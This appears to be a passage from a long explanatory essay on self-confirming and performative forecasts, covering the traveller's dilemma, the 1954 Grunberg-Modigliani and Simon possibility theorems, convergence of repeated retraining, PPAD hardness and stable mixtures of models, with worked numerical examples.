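Holt uses an example with 13 possible claims, from 80 to 200 cents in steps of ten, and μ set to 10. The example starts with a player who is sure the other will claim 80. With a 10-cent penalty, claiming 80 earns 80 and every higher claim earns 70. The difference is small, so the player claims 80 only 18% of the time and each of the other amounts about 7% of the time. The average claim is already 133.

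Suppose both players expect claims spread out in this way. High claims then look better than before because the other player may also claim a lot, so the average claim rises to 166. After two more rounds of the calculation, it reaches 178 and stays there. This is close to what people claimed when the penalty was 10 cents.

With a penalty of 50 cents, claiming more than 80 against a player who claims 80 would earn only 30. The same formula gives 80 a probability of about 93%, and the average claim stays near the minimum. The model therefore explains both the high and low claims with a single noise level. Capra and colleagues estimated μ at 8.3 from their data.

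The point where the calculation stops is called a logit equilibrium. It resembles a self-confirming forecast because, if players expect this spread of claims, their noisy responses produce the same spread. When penalties are small, the spread lies near the top of the range, even though the best response to any single claim above 80 is a lower claim.

Other explanations also fit the broad pattern. In *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008), players try to limit how much they might regret their choice. In Basu's original game, someone who writes 2 when their opponent writes 100 gets $4 but could have had $101 by writing 99, whereas someone who writes 100 never misses out on more than $3. Basu thinks altruism and mistakes explain much of what ordinary players do, but doubts that elaborate models fitted to the data teach much. He expects that clever players who care only about money would still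 choose large numbers, and considers it an open question why.

### Learning algorithms

Computer programs that learn from their payoffs are often better than people at exploiting small gains. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider two AI agents that each supply part of a service, where the overall quality is that of the weaker part. Each agent's payoff depends mostly on overall quality, but the agent that supplies the lower-quality part gets a small bonus. This is the traveller's dilemma again, and in its only equilibrium both agents supply the lowest quality. Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that typical learning algorithms, each maximizing only its own payoff, would converge to this equilibrium.

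Ramírez and colleagues found the same collapse in a model of evolution, in which claims that earn more than average become more common. Without mutation, the lowest claim took over the population whatever the bonus was. Mutation could prevent this by bringing back high claims, which earn well when paired with each other. At a mutation rate of 1%, the lowest claim became the most common only for bonuses above about 5, on a scale from 2 to 100.

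Whether an algorithm reaches the equilibrium also depends on which mistakes it learns to avoid. Many algorithms aim for low regret, which is the difference between what they earned and what the best single choice, repeated in every round, would have earned. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that low regret does not generally lead to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two algorithms playing Basu's game always write the same number as each other, using 97, 98, 99 and 100 equally often. Each earns $98.50 on average, and no single number would have earned more against the other's play, so neither has any regret. But an algorithm that also checked whether it should have written 99 every time it wrote 100 would find that it could have earned $1 more in those rounds, and would start to undercut.

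Algorithms can profit from failing to find the best response. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, tested 11 algorithms on 13 families of games. High regret usually went with low earnings, but in the traveller's dilemma it went with high earnings for every algorithm except one, which does not learn and always plays its part of a Nash equilibrium.

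A forecaster that refits its predictions to data is more like the undercutting algorithms than like Holt's students. Noise kept the students' claims high because it weakened their response to a small penalty. It does not weaken a fitted forecast's response in the same way, because the fit follows the average error even when single outcomes vary much more. Suppose each gift varied at random by about £100 around the donor's rule, a hundred times the £1 deduction. A recipient who started at £1,000,000 and always forecast the latest gift would still be down by about £500,000 after 500,000 rounds, give or take about £70,000.

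## Does a forecast that stays true once published always exist?

The recipient in Armstrong's story can at least be right, by forecasting zero. The economist Oskar Morgenstern doubted that a public economic forecast could be right at all. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he thought his colleagues' attempts in the 1920s to apply new statistical methods to the course of the economy were futile. In his 1928 thesis, he argued that any forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He believed this problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions of natural events.

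A forecaster can try to allow for the public's reaction by publishing a corrected figure, but the public will react to that figure too, so it will also be wrong, and so will the next one. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, say this infinite regress led to the belief that correct public forecasts might be impossible.

### The answers of 1954

Two replies to Morgenstern's argument appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied the price of a commodity in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. Both papers concluded that at least one forecast equals the outcome it produces if the response function is continuous and bounded. The function is continuous if the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, and bounded if the outcome stays within fixed limits, as a vote share stays between 0% and 100%.

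In Grunberg and Modigliani's market, the price depends on what suppliers expect it to be, and their expectations depend on the published forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them. They concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. If economists understood the market well enough to forecast it correctly in private, a correct public forecast would also be possible.

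In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) models groups containing "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In this model, Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion holds only if a significant share of the group are hermits. If everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is the forecaster's credibility. When trackers fully believe the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even if a correct private one is not.

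### Why the curve must cross the diagonal

To prove the case of a single number, take an outcome between 0 and 1, and let h(x) = g(x) − x be the amount by which the outcome g(x) exceeds the forecast x.

- At x = 0, h(0) = g(0), which is zero or more because the outcome can't be negative.
- At x = 1, h(1) = g(1) − 1, which is zero or less because the outcome can't exceed 1.

If h is zero at either end, that end is a self-confirming forecast. Otherwise h starts above zero and finishes below it. A continuous function that does this must equal zero somewhere in between, by the intermediate value theorem, and wherever h is zero, g(x) = x.

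Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the same argument as a drawing exercise. You can't join a point on the left edge of a square to a point on the right edge without lifting the pencil, leaving the square or touching the diagonal.

Without limits on the outcome, a continuous response does not guarantee that a correct forecast exists. If Armstrong's perverse donor, who gives £1 less than whatever is forecast, could also impose fines of any size, the donor's response would still be continuous, but no forecast would be correct.

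Simon was interested in bandwagon effects, in which voters join the side that looks stronger, and underdog effects, in which they rally to the weaker one. Suppose there is a bandwagon effect, and a candidate wins

48 + 0.3(P − 50)

per cent of the vote when newspapers publish a forecast of P per cent. A forecast of 0% would bring 33% of the vote, and a forecast of 100% would bring 63%, so the line must cross the diagonal. Setting the formula equal to P gives P = 33/0.7, or about 47.1%.

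If a pollster publishes 48%, the result will be 47.4%. If the pollster publishes 47.4% instead, the result will be 47.2%, which is the start of Morgenstern's regress. A pollster who knows the formula can skip these steps, publish 47.1% and be right. An underdog effect of the same strength would change the plus sign in the formula to a minus, and the self-confirming forecast would be about 48.5%.

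Naming the winner correctly is a much weaker test than predicting the vote share. If the newspapers publish 57%, the candidate wins, as forecast, but gets only 50.1%, so the forecast is off by about 7 points. If they publish 47.1%, the candidate loses, also as forecast, and gets the published 47.1%.

### Forecasts of several numbers

Many forecasts contain more than one number, and each outcome may depend on all of them. A forecast for three candidates might be too high for one and too low for another. The forecast as a whole is then neither above nor below the outcome, so the argument from the two ends of a line fails.

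Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers these cases. It states that a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. The possible vote shares of three candidates form a filled triangle, which meets these conditions. So if voters' reactions are continuous, at least one forecast is right about all three candidates at once.

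The theorem can fail for sets of other shapes. For example, the times of day form a ring, which is not convex. Suppose a 24-hour helpline announces its busiest time, and callers react so that the peak always comes three hours later. The response is continuous and bounded, but every announcement is three hours early.

Even in standard economic models, a correct forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

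### Responses that jump

In another version of Armstrong's story, the generous donor still gives £1 more than the recipient forecasts, but gives nothing if the forecast is above £1,999,999. No forecast is correct, because any forecast up to that limit is £1 too low and any forecast above it is far too high. If the recipient always forecasts the amount of the latest gift, the forecasts will rise £1 at a time to £2,000,000, drop to zero and start rising again.

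Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss a simpler example, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. A single contrarian voter could behave like this by voting yes only when the forecaster thinks a yes vote is no more likely than not. After a forecast of 0 the outcome is 1, and after a forecast of 1 it is 0, so repeated updating alternates between the two for ever. The best available forecast is one half, and even that misses by one half. (Farina and Perdomo prove that a forecaster who chooses at random among several models can avoid the problem.)

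Even when no self-confirming forecast exists, the errors can still be small. One of Armstrong's readers suggested a donor who gives £1 more than the forecast if it is below £1,000,000, and £1 less otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by exactly £1. If the recipient's first forecast were a whole number of pounds and each later forecast equalled the latest gift, the forecasts would end up alternating between £999,999 and £1,000,000.

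Jumps are common in practice because institutions often act on a forecast only when it passes a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of public schools that help pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is low. Suppose a pupil has a 70% chance of graduating without help and an 85% chance with it, and the school helps everyone with a forecast below 80%. No forecast can be correct for this pupil, because any forecast below 80% leads to help and a real chance of 85%, while any forecast of 80% or more leads to no help and a real chance of 70%.

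The cutoff causes this problem only because it lies between the two chances. A forecast of 70% would be correct if the school helped only pupils with forecasts below 60%, and a forecast of 85% would be correct if it helped everyone with a forecast below 90%.

The direction of the jump also matters. Suppose the school instead gave extra teaching to pupils with forecasts above 80%. Forecasts of 70% and 85% would then both be correct for the same pupil. When the forecast is a single number and the response is bounded, jumps can prevent a self-confirming forecast only if at least one is downward. This is because the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and an upward jump can't take it from above the diagonal to below it.

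Farina and Perdomo base their example on Wisconsin, which Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). They report that pupils' likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff there, and is higher for those below it. From 2012 to 2023 the state ran an early warning system that gave each pupil a score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically record the help they gave. Wisconsin's schools therefore did not follow a single rule like the one in the example, and we can't tell from the records which kind of help might have produced a jump.

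### Can the proof apply to whole votes?

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of continuous variables. Votes are whole numbers, so a vote share changes in steps, however small, and Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to variables that change in steps. Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish what is possible in society. He considered the proof unnecessary anyway, because experience already showed that published election forecasts can come true.

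Simon replied to Aubert and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). The cosmologist John Barrow raised the same objection, and the economist Steven Durlauf wrote in a review that Barrow's criticism of Simon missed the point. Barrow defended the objection in a letter to the Times Higher Education Supplement, *In short* (1998), answering that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

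Aubert and Barrow are right about the theorem, but in many elections the steps between whole votes make almost no difference. Suppose 1,000 people vote in the bandwagon example, and we round the formula's result to the nearest whole vote. The exact solution is 471.4 votes, which is impossible because votes come in whole numbers. But a forecast of 471 gives 471.3, which rounds to 471, and a forecast of 472 gives 471.6, which rounds to 472, so both forecasts are correct.

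Because votes come in whole numbers, a strong underdog effect can leave no correct forecast. If a candidate receives 941 votes minus the number forecast, only a forecast of 470.5 would be correct. A forecast of 470 brings 471 votes and a forecast of 471 brings 470, so each is wrong by one vote. Armstrong gave a similar answer to a reader who pointed out that gifts come in whole pennies. He wrote that, unless the response is extremely steep, a self-confirming forecast in the continuous model implies a nearly self-confirming one in real amounts.

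The objection is more serious when a few people decide the outcome, or when many people react to the same threshold. For the single contrarian voter, a straight line between the two possible results crosses the diagonal at half a vote, but a forecaster who has to say yes or no can't predict half a vote. In a large electorate, each person's decision changes abruptly, but the total can change almost smoothly if people switch at different forecasts.

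Whether the theorem is useful therefore depends on how people behave. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, another critique of Simon, mainly objects that the proof really depends on assumptions about society, not on mathematics. Opinions differ on how often those assumptions hold. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases where public forecasts defeat themselves. Richard Henshel criticised the theorem from the standpoint of social psychology in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem* (1995). According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), he thought continuous reactions were so unrealistic that the theorem rarely applies.

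### Finding the correct forecast

Even where a correct forecast exists, the proof doesn't provide a method for finding it. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a forecaster who keeps correcting for the public's reaction will eventually reach a correct forecast, as long as the corrections converge. Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake. Their theorem is about whether a correct forecast exists, and one may exist even if successive corrections never approach it.

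A forecaster has to know the response function to calculate the value directly. Palacio-Vera points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's market, the forecaster would have to know every equation in the model, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast, so public forecasters may never find the correct value. In the election example, if the forecast influenced voters only half as much, the slope would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and the correct forecast would rise from 47.1% to 47.6%.

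Computing a stable forecast can also be impractical when the forecast has many parts. Anagnostides and colleagues found that computing stable models can be hard once feedback is even slightly stronger than one-for-one, including when the forecaster uses squared error and the response is linear. A method that learns only by refitting the model to the data may need exponentially many fits.

The proof also does not show that the correct forecast is a good one. Perdomo observes that the 1954 standard requires only that forecasts match outcomes. Armstrong's perverse donor meets both conditions of the theorem, since the gift changes smoothly with the forecast and stays between zero and £2,000,000. A correct forecast must therefore exist, and it is the one that leaves the recipient with nothing.

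## Does repeated updating settle, and on which value?

Whether a forecaster's repeated updates converge on a self-confirming forecast depends largely on the feedback slope. When there are several self-confirming forecasts, the first published forecast can determine which one the updates approach.

### Straight-line responses

Suppose the response function is g(x) = s + βx, and let x\* be the self-confirming forecast, so that x\* = s + βx\*. Subtracting this equation from the updating rule gives

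next forecast − x\* = β × (current forecast − x\*).

Each round multiplies the distance from x\* by β, so the distance shrinks to zero only if β lies between −1 and 1. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) derives the same rule for statistical models whose predictions shift the average outcome in proportion to the prediction. The table shows five examples. All values are percentages, so outcomes cannot go below 0 or above 100.

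| Outcome after forecast x | Slope | First four forecasts | Where the forecasts end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.6x | 0.6 | 12, 17.2, 20.3, 22.2 | 25 |
| 90 − 0.5x | −0.5 | 80, 50, 65, 57.5 | 60 |
| 100 − x | −1 | 80, 20, 80, 20 | Alternating between 80 and 20 |
| 150 − 2x | −2 | 51, 48, 54, 42 | Alternating between 0 and 100 |
| 1.5x − 10 | 1.5 | 21, 21.5, 22.25, 23.4 | 100 |

The first row describes the newspaper that forecasts bank failures, and the second describes the radio station that announces how many drivers will take the coast road. When the slope is negative, each correction overshoots. In the coast road example, the overshoot halves each time, so the forecasts approach 60 from alternating sides.

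In the third and fourth rows, a forecast of 50 would be correct, but updating never reaches it from the starting values shown. With a slope of −2, the overshoot doubles each round until the forecasts reach the limits and alternate between them forever.

In the last row, the self-confirming forecast is 20. A forecaster who starts at 21 reaches 100 after 11 rounds, and one who starts at 19 reaches zero after 8. When the slope is exactly 1, as with Armstrong's donor, the forecast moves by the same amount each round.

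Updating can be slow even when the slope is below 1. A forecaster who starts 13 percentage points from the self-confirming value needs 10 rounds to get within a tenth of a point if the slope is 0.6. At a slope of 0.95 this takes 95 rounds, and at 0.99 it takes 485.

The response function has so far stayed the same from round to round, but Hardt also considers a background signal and slope that change over time. If the size of the slope always stays below a fixed limit less than 1, the influence of the first forecast still fades. Suppose newspapers in two identical towns start with forecasts of 12% and 80%, and the size of the slope never exceeds 0.6. After ten rounds their forecasts differ by at most about 0.4 of a point, even if conditions keep changing in the same way in both towns. But the forecasts may not settle on a single value, because the value they are approaching keeps changing.

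### Taming strong feedback

A forecaster whose forecasts oscillate can make them settle by correcting only part of the error each time. If the forecaster in the fourth row moves halfway from the old forecast to the latest outcome, the forecasts run 51, 49.5, 50.25, 49.9 and so on, settling on 50. Moving a fraction w of the way changes the slope from β to 1 − w + wβ, which is −0.5 in this example.

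Smaller steps do not help when the slope is above 1. With half steps, the slope of 1.5 in the last row becomes 1.25, so the forecasts still move away from 20, but more slowly.

Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can control strong positive feedback. His example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and features videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose the average watch time is 10 + 1.5x minutes when the platform predicts x. If the first prediction is 10 minutes, retraining without a penalty raises it to 25, then 47.5, then 81.25, and the predictions keep growing as long as the formula holds.

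Now suppose the platform minimizes the squared error plus δ times the square of the prediction. The updating rule becomes

next prediction = (s + βx)/(1 + δ),

which converges if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With δ equal to 1, the predictions rise from 10 to 12.5 and 14.4, and settle on 20 minutes.

The prediction settles at 20 minutes, but visitors then watch for 40. No self-confirming prediction exists here, because the formula puts it at minus 20 minutes and watch time can't be negative. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that a penalty strong enough to force convergence may remove the equilibria that mattered in the original problem.

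### Curved responses

When the response function is curved, its slope differs from one forecast to another. Near a self-confirming forecast, the curve is almost straight, so its slope there can be used as β. If that slope is between −1 and 1, nearby forecasts move closer with each update, and the fixed point is attracting. If it is above 1 or below −1, they move away, and the fixed point is repelling.

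In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the response to an announced probability p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-confirming. At p = 0.6 the slope is 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3), or 1.225. The same calculation gives 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so the forecasts at either end attract and the one in the middle repels.

Suppose one newspaper first publishes 55% and another, in an identical town with an identical bank, publishes 65%. Both then update repeatedly.

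| Updates so far | First forecast 55% | First forecast 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 66.0% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 88.7% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 89.9% |

The forecast chance of a run on the bank settles at 10% if the first published number is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above 60%. The first update barely changes the forecast in either case, so the editors would have little warning of how far it would eventually move.

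A single mistake can have the same effect after the forecast has settled. If a printing error changes a settled forecast of 10% to 55%, later updates will bring it back to 10%. If the error changes it to 65%, later updates will move it to 90%, even though nothing has changed except what the bank's depositors have read.

Oesterheld and colleagues note that under repeated updating, which self-confirming forecast is reached depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting value. They suggest this could make an AI forecaster that updates this way safer than one that picks the self-confirming forecast with the best score, because it would not be steering the outcome towards any goal. An unlucky starting value could still lead to a bad outcome for the bank's depositors.

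Repeated updating always settles if the response function is continuous, bounded and rising. If the first update raises the forecast, the higher forecast leads to an outcome at least as high as the previous one, so the next update can't lower it. The forecasts then rise or stay level, and because they can't pass the upper limit, they approach a self-confirming value. If the first update lowers the forecast, the same argument applies in reverse. Forecasts can therefore oscillate forever only if the response function falls somewhere.

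### Skipping the intermediate rounds

With a straight-line response, the forecaster doesn't have to wait for the updates to converge. Hardt shows that two updates are enough to work out the feedback slope, β, because each change in the forecast is β times the previous one. The newspaper that forecasts bank failures printed 12%, 17.2% and 20.32%. The forecast rose by 5.2 points and then 3.12, so β is 3.12/5.2, or 0.6. The background signal is 17.2 − 0.6 × 12, or 10, so the editors can go straight to the value where the updates would settle, which is 10/(1 − 0.6), or 25%.

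This shortcut can mislead a forecaster who wrongly assumes a straight-line response. In the bank-run example, the newspaper that starts at 55% next prints 53.82% and 52.35%. Fitting a straight line to these numbers gives a slope of about 1.24 and a self-confirming forecast of 59.8%. That is close to the repelling value of 60%, whereas ordinary updating would have settled on 10%. The shortcut also fails if the background signal or the slope changes between rounds, because the editors can't tell how much of each change comes from feedback.

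### The convergence theorem for statistical models

A statistical model usually makes many predictions at once, and its parameters, the numbers fitted to the data, determine all of them. Perdomo and colleagues found a condition under which retraining such a model converges. Write θ for the list of parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows when people use the model. The condition combines three quantities:

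- Sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data change. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The difference between two sets of data is the average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other, by the shortest route. Mathematicians call this the earth mover's distance.
- Smoothness, M, limits how much a change in the data can tilt the loss, which is the error the model is trying to minimize. If a data point moves by a distance d, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most Md.
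- Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upward on either side of the best fit. A model at distance d from the best fit has a loss at least γd²/2 higher.

Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

εM/γ < 1.

The distance from the stable model after k rounds is at most (εM/γ)ᵏ times the starting distance.

The proof follows a change in the model through one round of retraining. Moving the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εM. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum then moves by at most εM/γ. If εM/γ is less than one, each round brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

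For a single forecast judged by squared error, M and γ both equal 2, so they cancel. The condition then requires only that the response function's slope stay between −1 and 1, with some margin. It would guarantee convergence for the newspaper, where the slope is 0.6, and for the coast road, where it is −0.5.

The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the bank-run example, the slope exceeds 1 for forecasts between 30% and about 77%, reaching 1.245 at its steepest, so the theorem doesn't apply. The forecasts still settle from every starting point, but the theorem can't guarantee that they all settle on the same value.

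Perdomo and colleagues also proved that dropping any one of the three assumptions removes the guarantee of convergence. Suppose a model consists of one number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome y is εθ, and the loss is y times θ. For any fixed nonzero y, the loss is a straight line with no curvature, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. If θ starts slightly positive, so does y, and retraining sets θ to −1. The outcome then turns negative, and the next retraining sets θ to 1. Retraining keeps alternating between −1 and 1 however small ε is, even though a model with θ at zero would be stable.

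The theorem also assumes that small changes in the model produce small changes in the data, so it doesn't cover responses that jump at a cutoff.

### How far the stable model is from the optimal one

Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most

2Kε/γ,

where K limits how much the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If the sensitivity is small, the two kinds of model must be close together. Strong convexity is enough for this bound, so it holds even when retraining does not converge.

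For the newspaper's forecast of bank failures, K is 1, ε is 0.6 and γ is 2, so the bound is 0.6, or 60 percentage points. The actual gap is 25 points, because the stable forecast is 25% and the optimal one is zero. In the bank-run example the bound is more than 100 points, so it doesn't narrow the possible gap. The formula does not include the default outcome, so the stable and optimal forecasts could be close to each other but far from what would have happened without a forecast.

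### When feedback is stronger than the threshold

A forecaster of a single number can find a self-confirming value even when repeated updating fails, as long as the response is continuous and bounded. Suppose the forecaster publishes 50% and the outcome is lower. Some forecast between 0% and 50% must then be correct, so the forecaster tries 25% next, which halves the range again. Ten trials narrow the range to less than a tenth of a percentage point.

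This method depends on knowing whether the correct forecast lies above or below the one just tried. When a model has many parameters, there are too many directions for one trial to rule out half of the possibilities. Anagnostides and colleagues studied whether a better method could find a stable model quickly when εM/γ is above 1, and proved that the problem is PPAD-complete.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The basic example is a huge network of one-way roads between towns, where each town has at most one road in and at most one road out. A traveller starts in a town with a road out but none in. The traveller can never return to a town, so the journey must end somewhere. But there may be so many towns that following the roads would take too long, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every such network.

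Finding a stable model is PPAD-complete, which means it belongs to the class PPAD and is as hard as any problem in it. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is also PPAD-complete, so a fast method for either problem would give a fast method for the other. Anagnostides and colleagues think such a method is unlikely to exist.

Even when the response is a straight line, limits on the parameters make a stable model difficult to find. If each parameter must lie between 0 and 1, a stable model may have some at 0, some at 1 and others in between, and it isn't obvious which. With 20 parameters, there are about 3.5 billion combinations of these three cases.

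How far above 1 the feedback must be for the problem to become hard depends on the precision required. If the forecaster tolerates an error of 0.001, on the scale that Anagnostides and colleagues use, the problem is already hard when εM/γ is about 1.07. An efficient method still exists when εM/γ is extremely close to 1, and it also avoids the long waits of ordinary retraining just below that threshold. For problems with only two parameters, Anagnostides and colleagues proved hardness only when the required precision is extraordinarily fine.

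PPAD-completeness describes the worst cases. Some models with strong feedback are easy to stabilize, as the bank-run example shows, but no known fast method works for all of them.

### Choosing among models at random

Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by looking for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. The forecaster picks a model at random from a list for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average error on the data the mixture produces. In a school system, for example, each pupil would receive a prediction from a randomly chosen model and respond to that prediction.

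The forecaster builds the list with a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the extra error compared with using the best single model in every round, and an algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round falls towards zero whatever the outcomes are. Many standard methods are no-regret, including gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each result. Refitting to all past data is also no-regret under squared error.

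Regret and stability both compare models with the outcomes held fixed, as if a different model would have left them unchanged. If an algorithm produces T models, a mixture that picks each with equal probability is stable to within the regret per round, on average over the data drawn. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, so it holds even when their responses jump or the feedback is very strong.

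In the contrarian voter example, the outcome is 0 after a forecast above one half and 1 otherwise. A forecaster who starts at 0 and then always announces the average of all past outcomes will announce 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching one half. About half of the outcomes are 1, and no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on that record.

Although this mixture gives the forecaster no reason to switch to another fixed forecast, each forecast in it is still wrong by about one half. A mixture of 49% and 51%, for instance, has an average squared error of 0.2601, while the best fixed forecast for the same outcomes has an error of 0.25. Moving the two forecasts closer to 50% narrows the difference but can't remove it, because a forecaster who always announced exactly 50% would always see an outcome of 1.

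A no-regret method doesn't determine which value the forecasts settle near. In Armstrong's story, the cautious recipient uses such a method by forecasting the average of all past gifts, and the forecasts barely move from £1,000,000 in a million rounds. Each forecast is £1 too high, so the average squared error is 1. The best fixed forecast would have been the average gift, but its average squared error would still have been about 0.99999 because the gifts drifted downward. The million forecasts therefore form an almost perfectly stable mixture near £1,000,000, although the only self-confirming forecast is zero. If the recipient had started at £300,000, the mixture would have been equally stable there.

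Low regret also doesn't guarantee a small error, because a stable solution can be far from optimal. Farina and Perdomo leave open which kinds of response would make stable solutions optimal.

### Mixtures with fewer trials

A no-regret algorithm can require releasing many models, which is expensive. A large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs far fewer releases. Each release lets the forecaster rule out part of the remaining range of models, and at the end the forecaster calculates how often to use each model that was tried.

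For a model with d parameters and a tolerated error of τ, the number of releases grows roughly as d × log(1/τ). Halving the tolerated error therefore adds a fixed number of releases, whereas with the no-regret approach it at least doubles the total. When the tolerated error is small, no method can do much better in the worst case.

The method relies on a convex loss, meaning one with no separate dips in which a model could get stuck. Farina and Perdomo show that without convexity, there may be no mixture that is even approximately stable.

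It also produces mixtures that meet a slightly stricter standard. For a single forecast x judged by squared error, with outcome y, the average of

(x − y)(x − a)

must be close to zero or below it for every alternative forecast a. The cautious recipient's mixture fails this test. Here x − y is always 1, so choosing a = 0 makes the average equal to the average forecast, which is almost £1,000,000. Only mixtures of forecasts close to zero can pass.

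If εM/γ is at most 1, a forecaster can take any mixture of models that meets the stricter standard and average their parameters to get a single model that is stable to within the same tolerance. This works even when εM/γ is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can alternate forever. It does not work for the contrarian voter, whose response jumps. The mixture of 49% and 51% comes close to meeting the stricter standard, but its average is 50%, and a forecaster who announced 50% every time would always see an outcome of 1.

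## How much do background facts still matter?

Armstrong claimed that feedback, not background facts about the world, determines where a repeatedly refined forecast ends up. "Background facts" could mean either the default outcome or the background signal, s, in the response function g(x) = s + βx. The claim holds up much better for the default outcome than for the signal.

### The default and the signal

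A forecaster who announces a forecast every round never observes the default, so the default can affect the updates only by influencing the choice of the first forecast.

Suppose that in each of two towns, 10% + 0.6x of the banks fail after the local newspaper forecasts that x will fail. When the newspaper prints no forecast, 12% fail in the first town, but 40% fail in the second because gossip frightens depositors. Once the newspapers start publishing and updating forecasts, both forecasts settle on 25%. If the 10% in either town's formula were 12% instead, the forecast there would settle on 30%.

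The default and the signal are often connected, because people who hear no forecast still have expectations. If silence has the same effect as announcing some number e, the default is s + βe. Depositors in the first town behave as if they had read a forecast of 3.3%, and those in the second as if they had read 50%. A little algebra then gives

settled forecast − default = β × (default − e)/(1 − β).

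In the first town the gap is 0.6 × (12 − 3.3)/0.4, or about 13 percentage points. It is zero when e equals the default, that is, when people already expected the right result. Under this assumption, published forecasts move the outcome away from the default only where people's expectations were wrong, which is where they have the most to learn from a forecast.

### How feedback multiplies the signal

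The self-confirming forecast, s/(1 − β), is the signal s multiplied by 1/(1 − β). Announcing a forecast of zero leads to an outcome of s. Announcing s then leads to s + βs, and announcing that leads to s + βs + β²s. With further rounds, the sum approaches s/(1 − β) if β is between −1 and 1. Every term contains s, so the final value still depends on the signal.

Suppose a music site forecasts how many thousand downloads each new song will get, and listeners look up the songs with high forecasts. One song has a signal of 10 and another 11.

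| Feedback slope | Settled forecast, s = 10 | Settled forecast, s = 11 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The second song finishes 10% ahead at every slope. But stronger feedback widens the absolute gap between the songs, so the settled forecast becomes more sensitive to the signal.

The settled forecast becomes even more sensitive to the slope. If the first song's slope rose from 0.99 to 0.991, its forecast would settle at 1,111 instead of 1,000, a bigger change than an extra unit of signal would make. Someone who sees only the settled forecast can't tell how much of it is due to the signal and how much to the slope. A forecast of 100 could come from a signal of 10 and a slope of 0.9, a signal of 50 and a slope of 0.5, or a signal of 100 and no feedback.

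When the slope is negative, feedback reduces the effect of background facts on the settled forecast. On the coast road, where 90 − 0.5x percent of drivers follow a forecast of x, raising the 90 to 93 moves the settled forecast only from 60 to 62.

In the biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, the slope must stay below one half because a probability can't go above 1. The stable lean is therefore always less than twice the background lean.

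### A donor who partly keeps to the plan

Armstrong's original donor has a slope of exactly 1. He did not work out what would happen at lower slopes, so the following formula is an extension of his story. Suppose the donor has written a cheque for D, hears a forecast of P, takes a weighted average of the two and then subtracts £1:

gift = (1 − β)D + βP − 1.

Setting the gift equal to P and solving gives

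P = D − 1/(1 − β),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a cheque for £1,000,000, the results are as follows.

| Feedback slope | Weight on the original cheque | Settled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | £999,990 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | £999,000 |
| 0.99999 | 0.001% | £900,000 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0001% | £0 |
| 1 | None | £0 |

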